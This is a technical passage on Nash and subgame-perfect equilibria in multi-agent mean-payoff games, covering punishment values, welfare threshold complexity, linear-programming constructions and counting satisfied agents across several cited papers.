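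For the other direction, we build an equilibrium from the run and the bounds. Since π is ultimately periodic, a finite machine can generate it. Each agent's strategy contains a copy of this machine and records the current state of the game and a flag, which starts blank. While the flag is blank, the agent plays its part in π. If a single agent j deviates, all the others permanently set their flags to j and follow the table for punishing j.

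If nobody deviates, these strategies produce π. If j deviates, it departs from a zⱼ-secure move, so the game reaches a state where the punishers can hold j to at most zⱼ. The steps before that again do not affect the average. The deviation therefore gives j at most zⱼ ≤ payⱼ(π), so j gains nothing. The strategies can do anything when two agents deviate together, because the Nash condition covers only agents who deviate alone.

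Both halves of the proof use the fact that a mean payoff does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. GR(1) goals have the same property, and Gutierrez and colleagues prove a similar theorem for such goals. In that version, if an agent misses its goal on the run, the others must be able to prevent it from achieving the goal after any deviation. An LTL goal such as F p lacks this property, because once p has held, no later punishment can make the goal fail.

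### The procedure

The theorem reduces E-Nash for mean-payoff games to a search for a path in a graph:

1. Compute punᵢ(s) for every agent i and every state s.
2. Guess a bound zᵢ for each agent i from among its punishment values.
3. Delete every move that fails to be zᵢ-secure for at least one agent i.
4. In the remaining graph, look for an ultimately periodic run that satisfies the specification and pays each agent i at least zᵢ.

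As printed, the third step of Gutierrez and colleagues also removes the states where punᵢ(s) ≤ zᵢ. This appears to be a slip, because in those states the others can hold i to its bound. The theorem rules out the states where punᵢ(s) > zᵢ, and deleting the insecure moves already excludes them. If such a state had a zᵢ-secure move, the others could play their part in that move and afterwards hold i to zᵢ, so the state's punishment value could not exceed zᵢ.

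With m states and n agents, there are at most mⁿ guesses, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of agents. The specification matters only in the last step, which for GR(1) is a linear program that can also include a welfare threshold.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every punishment value is 1, so both bounds are 1 and every move is secure. An ultimately periodic run is therefore an equilibrium run exactly when each agent averages at least 1.

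| Repeating cycle | Mean payoffs | Equilibrium run? |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | yes |
| CD, DC | 2.5, 2.5 | yes |
| DD | 1, 1 | yes |
| CC, CD, CD | 1, 4⅓ | yes |
| CC, CD, CD, CD | ¾, 4½ | no |
| CD | 0, 5 | no |

In the fourth row, the first agent always cooperates while the second defects in two steps out of three. The first agent still cannot do better by deviating, because the second would respond to any defection by defecting forever. Adding one more CD to the cycle would lower the first agent's average payoff to ¾, and it would then do better to defect forever.

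Any state of this game can follow any other, so a run can mix the four states in any rational proportions. Plotted with one agent's payoff on each axis, the possible payoff pairs fill a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). The equilibrium condition cuts off the corners at (5, 0) and (0, 5), leaving a smaller quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓).

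The guess matters when punishment values differ between states. Suppose the first agent starts by making a permanent choice to enter the Prisoner's Dilemma or stay out. Staying out gives it a payoff of 2 forever and gives the second agent 0. At the start and outside, the punishment value is now 2 for the first agent and 0 for the second. Inside the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1 for both.

- If z₁ = 1, no run is left. Every move at the start is insecure for the first agent, because it can always secure 2 by staying out.
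- If z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, every move is secure. The runs that pass enter the Prisoner's Dilemma and pay the first agent at least 2 and the second at least 1, so permanent defection is no longer among them.
- If z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, entering is insecure for the second agent, which could secure 1 inside. The run that stays out remains, and it passes because it pays exactly 2 and 0.

The game has equilibrium runs of both kinds, and an algorithm that tried only one pair of bounds would miss some of them.

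### Who commits first

In the definition of the punishment value, the other agents commit to their strategies before agent i replies. When agents move simultaneously, reversing this order can change the value. In repeated matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails at every step. The first gets 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0.

If the second agent commits to a deterministic machine, the first can predict every coin and match it, so the first agent's punishment value is 1. The second agent's is also 1, by the same reasoning. But only one of them gets 1 at any step, so their mean payoffs on an ultimately periodic run add up to 1, and no run gives both of them a mean payoff of 1. The theorem therefore correctly implies that the game has no equilibrium.

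If the order were reversed, each agent would have to commit first, and the other could thwart it at every step. Both values would be 0, so every run would pass the test, including the one on which the coins always match, even though the second agent could gain by turning its coin over.

The problem does not arise when agents take turns. The punishment value is then the same regardless of who commits first, and Ummels and Wojtczak cite a theorem of Thuijsman and Raghavan that every turn-based mean-payoff game has an equilibrium in deterministic finite-state strategies. If agents could randomize, they would hold each other to ½ in matching pennies. However, Ummels and Wojtczak prove that when randomized strategies are allowed, no algorithm can decide in general whether a concurrent mean-payoff game has an equilibrium.

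Gutierrez and colleagues define the punishment value as the most that i can achieve against adversarial opponents, which leaves the order implicit. Almagor, Alur and Bansal (2018), in *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games*, spell it out. In their games every move costs each agent something, and each agent wants to reach one of its target states as cheaply as possible. An agent that never gets there has an infinite cost. They define the punishment from a state as

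max over σ₋ᵢ of min over σᵢ of costᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ).

The maximum and minimum are swapped because agents want low costs but high payoffs, and the other agents still commit first. Almagor and colleagues explain in a remark that these punishers must choose their strategy before they know how the agent will deviate.

The values are easier to compute here than for mean payoffs. The algorithm starts with 0 at agent i's target states and infinity everywhere else. In each round, it updates every state by finding i's lowest-cost reply to each possible choice of actions by the other agents and keeping the highest of these costs. The cost of a reply is the cost of the move plus the current value of the next state. The values stop changing after at most as many rounds as there are states, so the computation takes polynomial time.

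The test on runs changes only in that costs add up from the beginning, so the steps before a deviation count. For every step of the run and every other action open to i, the test adds i's cost so far, the cost of the deviating move and the cost of the punishment from the state that move leads to. The run passes if this sum is never less than i's total cost on the run. In the equilibrium strategies of Almagor and colleagues, the agents again follow the run and punish the first one to leave it.

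### When nobody knows who deviated

The flag in these strategies works because each agent sees all the others' actions and can tell at once who has deviated. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) drops this assumption. Its agents see only the states of the game, which suits distributed systems where components can observe the effects of one another's actions but not the actions themselves. An unexpected state then shows that some agent has deviated, but not always which one.

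A small example shows the difference. Three devices share a radio channel, and each gets a payoff of 1 per step as long as the first two stay silent. If either of these transmits, the channel jams and the third device has to lock out one of the two for good. From then on, the locked-out device gets 0, the other gets 2, and the third still gets 1. If the third device can see who transmitted, it locks out that device, and permanent silence is an equilibrium run. If it sees only that the channel has jammed, its strategy has to lock out the same device whichever one transmitted. The other device can then raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by transmitting, so silence is not an equilibrium run.

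To handle such cases, Bouyer and colleagues replace the flag with a set of suspects. They translate the question of whether a run π comes from an equilibrium into a game between two players, Eve and Adam, which they call the suspect game. Eve tries to show that π is an equilibrium run, and Adam tries to show that some agent would gain by leaving it. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, sets out the rules as follows:

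1. The game is in a state s with a set P of suspects, which contains all the agents at first. Eve proposes a joint action.
2. Adam sees the proposal and chooses the next state s′. He can obey Eve and pick the state that her proposal leads to, or pick another one.
3. Every agent that could not have brought about s′ by changing only its own action drops out of P.

If Adam follows Eve's proposal, no agent leaves P. The set never grows, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if no agent that remains in P gets more from the resulting run than from π. If P ends up empty, she wins automatically, because no single agent could have produced that run. Adam answers after seeing Eve's proposal, so the order of commitment is the same as for punishment values.

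Bouyer and colleagues prove that π comes from an equilibrium exactly when Eve has a winning strategy from every position reached as she proposes the moves of π and Adam obeys. In the radio example, she proposes silence and Adam chooses the jammed state, which leaves the first two devices as suspects. Whichever one Eve has the third device lock out, the other gets 2 instead of 1, so Eve loses.

The number of reachable pairs of a state and a suspect set in the suspect game is polynomial in the size of the original game, even though n agents have 2ⁿ subsets, provided that the original game's description lists every transition. If k agents could each have caused a deviation at some state, each had at least two actions there, so the description lists at least 2ᵏ transitions from that state, which is at least the number of subsets of the k suspects. The construction works for any preferences agents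 have over runs, and Bhaduri uses it in algorithms that count satisfied agents.

### Whether the threats are credible

The punishers in all these constructions disregard their own payoffs, which self-interested agents may not do. Brice gives the example of a car park with a single entrance, too narrow for two cars to pass. A sensible protocol gives priority to cars that are leaving and lets the two sides alternate when there are queues. The protocol could enforce this by requiring all the other cars to stop forever if any car goes out of turn. No car then gains by jumping the queue, so the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But the other drivers also want to reach their destinations, so it is hard to believe that they would stay put.

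Game theorists call this a non-credible threat. The usual remedy is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that arise only if a player deviates.

In another of Brice's examples, Adélaïde and then Barthélémy can sign a document, and they earn money only if both sign. Suppose each gets 1 if both sign and 0 otherwise. If neither plans to sign, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so their plans form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because if Adélaïde did sign, Barthélémy would gain by signing too.

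Brice adapts the test on runs by raising the punishment values. Adélaïde's punishment value starts at 0, because Barthélémy can refuse to sign. But refusing would give Barthélémy less than the 1 he can secure at his turn by signing. If we allow only punishments that give each punisher at least its own punishment value, he can no longer refuse, and Adélaïde's value rises to 1. Runs on which they do not sign then fail the test.

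Brice calls the function that turns old bounds into new ones the negotiation function. In turn-based mean-payoff games, a run comes from a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it respects some set of bounds that this function leaves unchanged. Applying the function repeatedly may never reach such a set, so Brice finds the bounds by other means. Deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium keeps all payoffs within given limits is NP-complete, as it is for Nash equilibria. Subgame perfection is stricter than the Nash condition, and some turn-based mean-payoff games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. For these games, Brice also considers a weaker version in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

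In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the stricter condition excludes none of the equilibrium runs. Suppose the agents follow a run that gives each of them at least 1, and both defect forever if either departs from it. Permanent defection is an equilibrium, so neither agent has a reason to stop punishing. The conditional machine, which defects only after the other agent has defected, does not meet the stricter condition. If one agent defects once by mistake, its machine keeps cooperating, so the other agent would get 3 by forgiving the mistake but only 1 by punishing it.

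In practice, the importance of the objection depends on who can change the strategies once play has begun. A program that its owner cannot replace will carry out a punishment even if the punishment hurts its owner. If owners can update their programs, they have a reason to drop any punishment that hurts them, and an equilibrium that depends on it may not last. Even credible threats can put the group at risk, because the strategies in the theorem never stop punishing once they start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single faulty action can permanently reduce the agents' total payoff from 6 to 2.

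## Checking welfare thresholds when payoffs are long-run averages

The test on single runs turns a question about strategies into a search for a path, and a welfare requirement adds a condition on that path. The welfare threshold problem with a specification is to decide whether some equilibrium run satisfies the specification and has welfare of at least a given number t. A second version requires welfare of at most t, which matters to a designer who wants to know how badly the agents might fare. Gutierrez and colleagues determine the complexity of both versions when welfare is the sum or the minimum of the agents' payoffs.

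| Question about equilibrium runs | LTL specification | GR(1) specification |
|---|---|---|
| Is some sum at least t? At most t? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Is some minimum at least t? At most t? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

The proofs extend the procedure for E-Nash. Welfare matters only in the procedure's last step, which searches for an ultimately periodic run that satisfies the specification and gives each agent i a payoff of at least its guessed bound zᵢ.

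### The sum as the payoff of an extra agent

For utilitarian welfare, Gutierrez and colleagues add an agent n + 1 to the game. Its weight in each state is the sum of the other agents' weights there, and the transition function ignores its actions. The new agent cannot influence the run, so it cannot gain by deviating, and the other agents have the same options as before. The equilibrium runs therefore stay the same. The new agent's payoff is the sum of the original payoffs, and requiring it to be at least t has the same form as the bounds the procedure already checks.

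This works because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums on an ultimately periodic run. If the repeating cycle has L states s₁, …, s_L, then

Σᵢ (1/L) · Σₖ wᵢ(sₖ) = (1/L) · Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢ(sₖ).

Both sides add up the same finite table of weights, the left side agent by agent and the right side state by state.

The equation can fail on runs that never settle into a cycle. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a run alternates between CD and DC in stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. The weights total 5 at every step, so the extra agent's mean payoff is 5. But by the end of each stretch in CD, the first agent has spent only about a third of its time in DC. Its running average keeps falling back towards 5/3, and because mean payoff is a lower limit, its payoff is 5/3. The second agent's payoff is also 5/3, so the two add up to only 10/3. Najib (2026) states in *Alternating-Time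 Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* that the mean payoff of the total is never less than the sum of the mean payoffs, and that the two are equal when every agent's running average converges. The running averages always converge when the agents use finite-state strategies.

With an LTL specification φ, the last step of the procedure becomes a model-checking problem. Gutierrez and colleagues use an extension of LTL, due to Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, in which formulas can also compare mean payoffs with constants. They search for a path that satisfies

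φ ∧ mp(1) ≥ z₁ ∧ … ∧ mp(n) ≥ zₙ ∧ mp(n + 1) ≥ t.

Model checking for this language needs only polynomial space, and so does trying the guesses one by one. For the "at most" version, the last condition becomes mp(n + 1) ≤ t.

### The minimum as a set of bounds

Egalitarian welfare cannot be treated in the same way, with an extra agent whose weight in each state is the smallest of the others' weights. Unlike a sum, a minimum can differ depending on whether it is taken before or after averaging. On a run that alternates between CD and DC, the smallest weight is 0 at every step, so the extra agent's mean payoff is 0. Both original agents have a mean payoff of 2.5, so the egalitarian welfare is 2.5.

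Gutierrez and colleagues instead use the fact that the minimum payoff is at least t exactly when every agent's payoff is at least t. They add the conditions mp(i) ≥ t for every agent i, joined by "and". They call the "at most" version similar, but it needs "or" in place of "and", because the minimum is at most t whenever at least one agent's payoff is. An algorithm can handle the "or" by running one search per agent.

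The Nash product has the same difficulty as the minimum. On the alternating run, the product of the two weights is 0 at every step, while the product of the payoffs is 6.25. No short list of bounds on single payoffs can replace a bound on the Nash product, so the theorems do not extend to it directly. A weighted sum of payoffs does not have this difficulty, because the extra agent can receive the weighted total.

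### The linear program

With a GR(1) specification, the search for a path no longer requires model checking. A run satisfies a GR(1) formula if some condition on the left of the arrow holds only finitely often, or if all the conditions on the right hold infinitely often. Gutierrez and colleagues write a linear program (a system of linear equations and inequalities) for each case.

After the deletion of insecure moves, each remaining edge e of the graph gets a variable xₑ, which stands for the number of times the repeating cycle uses that edge. Let s(e) be the state where e starts. The constraints are as follows:

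1. Every xₑ is at least 0, and together they add up to at least 1.
2. At every state, the variables of the incoming edges have the same total as those of the outgoing edges, because a cycle leaves each state as often as it enters it.
3. For every agent i, the sum of xₑ · (wᵢ(s(e)) − zᵢ) over all edges is at least 0. Dividing by the total of the xₑ shows that this is the condition that i's average is at least zᵢ.
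4. In a program for a condition on the left, the edges that start where the condition holds have a total of 0, so the cycle avoids those states. In the program for the right-hand side, each condition has a total of at least 1, so the cycle visits a state where it holds.

A formula with m conditions on the left leads to m + 1 programs, and a solution to any one of them is enough. A solution may contain fractions, but multiplying all the variables by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers without violating any constraint.

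The welfare condition changes the third group of constraints. To require that the agents' payoffs sum to at least t, the program adds the constraint Σₑ xₑ · (w(s(e)) − t) ≥ 0 for the extra agent, where w is the total weight of a state. For a sum of at most t, it uses t − w(s(e)) instead. To require a minimum payoff of at least t, the program replaces each zᵢ with the larger of zᵢ and t and needs no new constraint. For a minimum of at most t, the algorithm picks an agent j and adds the constraint that j's average is at most t. If it finds no solution, it tries the other agents in turn.

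Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The guesses, which are the bounds zᵢ and the punishers' tables that justify them, are short and can be checked quickly. The threshold problems are therefore in NP.

### The rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma

The rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma, with weights (3, 30) in CC, (0, 50) in CD, (5, 0) in DC and (1, 10) in DD, shows what the equilibrium condition costs. The agents' punishment values are now 1 and 10. As in the original game, every move is secure, and a run's payoffs depend only on the fractions of time p that it spends in the four states. The best equilibrium sum is the solution of this program:

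- maximise 33·p(CC) + 50·p(CD) + 5·p(DC) + 11·p(DD)
- subject to 3·p(CC) + 5·p(DC) + p(DD) ≥ 1
- and 30·p(CC) + 50·p(CD) + 10·p(DD) ≥ 10,

where the fractions are not negative and add up to 1.

The planner's optimum is CD forever, which has a sum of 50 but gives the first agent 0, when that agent could secure 1 by defecting. Spending a third of the time in CC raises the first agent's payoff to 1 with the smallest loss in the sum. For example, repeating CC once and then CD twice gives the agents 1 and 43⅓, a sum of 44⅓.

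We can show that no equilibrium does better by adding, to each state's total weight, 17/3 times the amount by which the first agent's weight exceeds 1. This gives 44⅓ for CC and CD, 27⅔ for DC, and 11 for DD, so the average over any run is at most 44⅓. On an equilibrium run the first agent averages at least 1, so the added term averages at least 0, and the average total weight is at most 44⅓. Each further unit that the first agent had to receive on average would lower the best total by 17/3, as long as the run still had time in CD to convert into CC.

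When welfare is the minimum of the agents' payoffs, the planner's best run gives each agent 4.6875, but the second agent can secure 10 by defecting. The second agent therefore gets at least 10 on every equilibrium run. The first agent can never get more than 5, so the minimum on these runs is always the first agent's payoff. Among equilibrium runs, that payoff is highest when the agents play CC once for every two times they play DC, which gives them 4⅓ and 10 respectively.

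| Welfare function | Planner's best run | Welfare | Best equilibrium run | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | CD forever | 50 | CC once, CD twice, repeated | 44⅓ |
| Minimum | CC 5 times, DC 27 times, repeated | 4.6875 | CC once, DC twice, repeated | 4⅓ |

For a threshold of 45 on the sum, the answer is therefore no, although some runs in the graph exceed it. In both rows, the equilibrium condition lowers welfare because it protects the agent that the planner would leave worse off. Under the sum, the first agent gets 1 instead of 0, and under the minimum, the second agent gets 10 instead of 4.6875.

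### Why the problems are hard

The matching lower bounds follow from choosing a threshold t that every run meets. If t is the smallest total weight of any state, the players' payoffs sum to at least t on every run, so the welfare threshold problem becomes E-Nash. For mean-payoff goals, E-Nash is NP-hard with a GR(1) specification and PSPACE-hard with an LTL one. The same argument works for the minimum payoff if t is the smallest weight in the game, and for the "at most" versions if t is the largest possible value.

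These reductions make the welfare requirement trivial, so they don't settle whether checking welfare on its own is easy. A construction that Ummels and Wojtczak use for bounds on individual payoffs shows that it isn't. It translates a propositional formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or not X₂", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

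The game has one agent for each variable and another agent, called the guide. Play cycles through the clauses in order indefinitely, and at each clause the guide picks one of the alternatives. If it picks Xᵢ, agent i gets 0 in the next state. If it picks "not Xᵢ", agent i may end the cycle by moving to a final state. Each variable's agent gets 1 in all other states, including the final one. The guide gets 1 during the cycle and 0 after it ends.

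If the guide keeps picking both Xᵢ and "not Xᵢ", agent i averages less than 1 and gains by ending the tour. For example, with the two clauses "X₁" and "not X₁", the tour has four states and agent 1 gets 0 in one of them, so it averages ¾ and has a reason to leave. If the guide's picks follow a satisfying assignment, every agent with a chance to leave already gets 1. So the tour can go on forever in an equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

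A small adjustment turns this into a question about welfare alone. During an endless tour, every agent averages at least ½, because it gets 0 in at most every second state. Once the tour ends, the guide gets 0. Some equilibrium therefore has a minimum of at least ½ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the sum, multiplying the guide's weights by n + 1, where n is the number of variables, leaves the equilibria unchanged, but an endless tour now has a sum of at least n + 1, and a tour that ends has a sum of n. The two threshold problems are thus NP-hard even without a specification and even in turn-based games, which always have an equilibrium.

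The construction needs a new agent for every variable. Ummels and Wojtczak leave open the exact complexity for a bounded number of agents. In that case, there are only polynomially many possible guesses for the bounds, and each linear program takes polynomial time to solve. The remaining obstacle is computing the punishment values, but fast algorithms exist for this when the weights are small. Checking a game with a large graph, few agents and small weights is therefore feasible.

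### Finding the best value by bisection

A designer will usually want to know the best welfare of any equilibrium, which a single yes or no does not give. Gutierrez and colleagues approximate it by repeatedly halving an interval. For the sum, the interval runs from a, the total of the agents' smallest weights, to b, the total of their largest weights. The algorithm first checks that some equilibrium satisfies the specification at all. It then asks the threshold question for the midpoint and keeps the upper half of the interval if the answer is yes and the lower half if it is no. To bring the error below ε, it needs

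⌈log₂((b − a)/ε)⌉

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up.

In the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma, a = 0 and b = 5 + 50 = 55. The first five midpoints are 27.5 (yes), 41.25 (yes), 48.125 (no), 44.6875 (no) and about 42.97 (yes), which leaves an interval less than 2 wide around the true value of 44⅓. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes 13 rounds. Multiplying all weights by 1,000 would add only about 10 more, so the number of rounds is rarely a problem. However, each round requires solving an NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem. The same procedure with the "at most" question gives the worst equilibrium welfare.

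The paper gives the interval from a to b for both welfare functions, but this interval is correct only for the sum. If two agents each get 3 in every state, a and b are both 6, but egalitarian welfare, which is the minimum, is 3. For egalitarian welfare, the interval should run from the smallest weight of any agent to the lowest of the agents' largest weights. In the rescaled game, this interval runs from 0 to 5, so 9 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01.

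In a game with few agents and no specification, an algorithm can skip the bisection. It can use the linear program to maximise welfare directly for every guess, as in the worked example, and keep the highest result.

### Frequencies that no cycle can match

The constraints of the linear program require the chosen edges to leave each state as often as they enter it, but do not require them to form a single cycle. Suppose a game begins with a permanent choice between two states, one that gives payoffs of (2, 0) forever and one that gives (0, 2). Setting the variable of each self-loop to 1 satisfies the balance constraint and gives both agents an average of 1, but every actual run gives one of them 0.

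Other papers avoid this problem by requiring the graph to be strongly connected, meaning that every state can reach every other. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that a solution yields a path with the required payoffs in such a graph. Steeples, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2021), in *Mean-Payoff Games with ω-Regular Specifications*, study specifications about which states a run visits infinitely often. Their algorithm guesses the set of those states and rejects the guess if the resulting graph is not strongly connected. Gutierrez and colleagues' published program lacks this condition. Solving it separately for each reachable strongly connected part of the graph removes the false solution above.

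A subtler problem remains within a strongly connected graph. Consider a game with three agents and three states.

| State | Weights | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 2 | A, M |
| B | 0, 2, 2 | B, M |
| M | 0, 0, 2 | A, B |

The third agent chooses every move and gets 2 whatever it does, so nobody can gain by deviating and every run is an equilibrium run. The minimum is the lower of the first two agents' payoffs.

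If the third agent spends k steps in A, passes through M, spends k steps in B and passes through M again, the cycle has 2k + 2 steps and the first two agents each average k/(k + 1). This is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.9 for k = 9 and 0.99 for k = 99. No ultimately periodic run gives both of them an average of 1. Their weights add up to 2 in each of A and B but to 0 in M, so both can average 1 only if the cycle avoids M. A cycle that avoids M stays in A or in B, so one of the two agents averages 0.

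For finite-state strategies, the answer to the threshold question is therefore yes for every t below 1 and no for t = 1. But the linear program also gives a yes for t = 1, because it can set the variables of the two self-loops to 1 and all the others to 0, as if the run could jump between A and B without passing through M.

The program's answer would be correct for agents with unlimited memory. The third agent could stay for 1 step in each of A and B, then 2 steps in each, then 3, and so on. After k such rounds, the first two agents average (k + 1)/(k + 3), which tends to 1 because the passages through M take up a shrinking share of the run. A finite machine cannot produce this run because it would have to count without limit.

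The example agrees with known results on games with several mean payoffs. In *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) study two-player games in which one player has to keep several long-run averages above given thresholds against an opponent. They show that this player may need infinite memory, but they concentrate on finite memory as the relevant case for building real systems. According to *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012), deciding who wins is coNP-complete with finite memory and also, when the averages are lower limits, with infinite memory. Najib cites a lemma from that work showing that a player who can secure a list of thresholds with infinite memory can come as close as it likes to all of them with finite memory, so the answers for finite and infinite memory can differ only at the boundary.

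A specification can create the same gap for the sum. The three agents' weights total 4 in A and B and 2 in M. If the specification is GF M, which requires the run to visit M infinitely often, the sum can approach 4 but not reach it. Here the linear program gives the correct answer, because its fourth group of constraints accounts for the visits to M. Getting close to the limit also takes a lot of memory. Najib proves that in a similar two-state game, where the limit is 1, reaching an average of 1 − 1/b takes a machine with at least b/2 internal states, so an average of 0.999999 would need at least half a million.

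### When the gap affects the equilibria themselves

A designer can usually tolerate narrowly missing a threshold. The gap matters more if the agents' own bounds lie on the boundary. We can extend the game so that the first agent, and then the second, chooses at the start whether to enter or leave. If either leaves, play stays forever in a state that pays (1, 1, 2). If both enter, play moves to M, and the third agent now gets 100 in each of the states A, B and M.

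With unlimited memory, the third agent can give each of the others exactly 1 inside. Neither gains by leaving, so there is an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1, 100) and a sum of 102. With finite-state strategies, at least one of the first two agents gets less than 1 inside and prefers to leave. Play therefore ends outside with a sum of 4 in every finite-state equilibrium, but the linear program accepts a threshold of 102. If the agents ignored gains of 0.01 or less, the third agent could use stretches of 99 steps, and the sum would be 101.98.

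This game is also a counterexample to a corollary that Steeples and colleagues state without a separate proof. According to the corollary, if some equilibrium satisfies a specification, then some finite-memory equilibrium does too. In this game, the equilibrium with unlimited memory satisfies the specification that the run visits A infinitely often, but no finite-memory equilibrium does. Their NP-completeness result for arbitrary strategies does not depend on the corollary.

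The complexity results of Gutierrez and colleagues also hold, because the algorithm for GR(1) specifications can check connectivity in polynomial time. The sum of two solutions of the linear program is also a solution, so the algorithm can find one that uses every edge that appears in any solution. If these edges form one connected piece, the balance constraint guarantees a single closed route that uses each edge the required number of times, and this route is the repeating cycle. If they form several pieces, any single closed route must lie within one of them, so the algorithm repeats the test on each piece separately. In the three-state game with t = 1, the pieces are the self-loops at A and B. Neither passes the test, so the algorithm correctly answers no.

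The gap also changes what bisection computes. With finite-state strategies, there may be no best equilibrium, only a value that equilibria approach but never reach. Bisection then converges to that value, as Najib notes for a related optimisation problem.

### What a planner can compute

The planner's optimum is much easier to find, because the planner needs no punishment values and has no bounds to guess. For the sum, a fast algorithm that Richard Karp published in 1978 for this kind of problem finds the best reachable cycle. Let m be the number of states that play can reach, and let Dₖ(v) be the highest total weight that a path of exactly k steps can collect on its way from the initial state to v. The best average is

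max over v of min over k < m of (Dₘ(v) − Dₖ(v)) / (m − k),

where the formula skips the terms for which no path of the given length exists. The values Dₖ follow from Dₖ₋₁ by one pass over the edges, so the running time grows with the number of states times the number of edges.

In the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma, m = 4. The first step from CC yields 33 and each later step can yield 50, so D₁ to D₄ are 33, 83, 133 and 183 for every state. For v = CD, the fractions for k = 1, 2 and 3 all equal 50. For v = CC, there is also a path of length 0, which lowers the minimum to 183/4 = 45.75. The largest minimum over all states is 50, the average from staying in CD.

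For the minimum, the planner solves a linear program in each strongly connected part of the graph, maximising y subject to the balance constraint and the requirement that every agent's average be at least y. In the rescaled game, the solution mixes CC and DC so that the two agents' average payoffs are equal. If p is the fraction of time in CC, then 3p + 5(1 − p) = 30p, which gives p = 5/32.

Ummels and Wojtczak prove a general version of this result. An algorithm can take a graph with any number of weight functions, each with a lower and an upper limit, and decide in polynomial time whether some infinite path keeps all the averages within their limits. The connectivity test above extends this to finite-state strategies for "at least" thresholds. A GR(1) specification adds only the m + 1 cases described earlier, so the planner's problem remains polynomial. An LTL specification makes it PSPACE-complete,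 because the problem then includes model checking.

### Comparing like with like

In their conclusion, Gutierrez and colleagues remark that their welfare problems have lower complexity than the analysis of individual preferences alone. This would be surprising, because their welfare problems include searching for an equilibrium. The remark is true compared with the 2EXPTIME-complete problems of earlier work, but the agents in those problems have LTL goals, and the comparison changes when the goals are the same.

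| Problem | Agents' goals | LTL specification | GR(1) specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Nash | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| E-Nash | Mean payoff | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Sum or minimum of some equilibrium at least t | Mean payoff | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Sum or minimum of some run at least t | Not considered | PSPACE-complete | polynomial |

The second and third rows are identical, so adding a welfare threshold does not change the complexity class of E-Nash. The drop from 2EXPTIME comes entirely from replacing LTL goals with mean payoffs, and a designer gets it with or without a welfare threshold. The threshold also adds little in practice. The constructions need one more constraint for a threshold on the sum, and requiring a minimum of at least t only changes existing constraints.

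The last row shows that, with a GR(1) specification, the difficulty comes from requiring runs that self-interested agents would keep to. Optimising welfare over all runs takes polynomial time, and adding this requirement makes the problem NP-complete. With an LTL specification, both tasks are in the same complexity class because model checking alone is already PSPACE-hard.

Mean-payoff goals have lower complexity than LTL goals, but they cannot express everything that LTL can. An agent with a mean-payoff goal is indifferent to anything that happens only finitely often, so it cannot represent an owner who needs a parcel to arrive once, a goal that LTL expresses as F delivered. A designer whose agents have such goals cannot obtain the lower complexity by rewriting the goals as long-run averages, because the rewritten game would have different equilibria.

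## Counting satisfied agents, Pareto optimality and the core

When each agent either meets its goal or misses it, every payoff is 1 or 0, and utilitarian welfare is the number of satisfied agents. Egalitarian welfare is 1 if everyone is satisfied and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't distinguish a run that satisfies nobody from one that satisfies all agents but one. The welfare threshold problem is then to decide whether some equilibrium satisfies at least v agents. Bhaduri studies how hard this is for several kinds of goal that are simpler than general LTL formulas. The same paper considers Pareto optimality, which compares sets of satisfied agents without counting them.

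### Six kinds of goal

Whether a run meets one of these goals depends only on which states it visits and which of them it visits infinitely often.

- A reachability goal requires the run to visit a target state at least once.
- A safety goal requires the run never to visit an unsafe state.
- A Büchi goal requires the run to visit target states infinitely often.
- A co-Büchi goal requires the run to visit unsafe states only finitely often.
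- A parity goal gives every state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even.
- A Muller goal gives every state a colour and requires the set of colours that occur infinitely often to be on a given list.

The first four correspond to the LTL formulas F p, G ¬p, GF p and FG ¬p.

### The cost of counting

Bouyer and colleagues had already studied a related problem, in which the designer specifies for each agent whether it must be satisfied, must not be satisfied, or may be either. The table compares the complexity of that problem with Bhaduri's results for counting.

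| Goals | Each agent's result fixed | At least v agents satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | P-complete | in P |
| Parity | complete for P with parallel NP queries | NP-hard, in P with parallel NP queries |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

An NP query is a call to an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. Queries are parallel if the algorithm must submit them all before it receives any answers. For parity goals, Bhaduri leaves open whether counting is as hard as fixing the results.

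Counting satisfied agents does not raise the complexity, even though a count leaves open which agents are to be satisfied. An algorithm for a problem in NP can guess those agents together with the run. With 40 agents and a threshold of 20, a designer who could only fix results would have to check each of about 138 billion groups of 20.

These results assume that the input lists the outcome of every joint action. Bouyer and colleagues prove that when the input is more compact, fixing the agents' results is PSPACE-hard even for reachability, safety and Büchi goals.

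### A formula as a game

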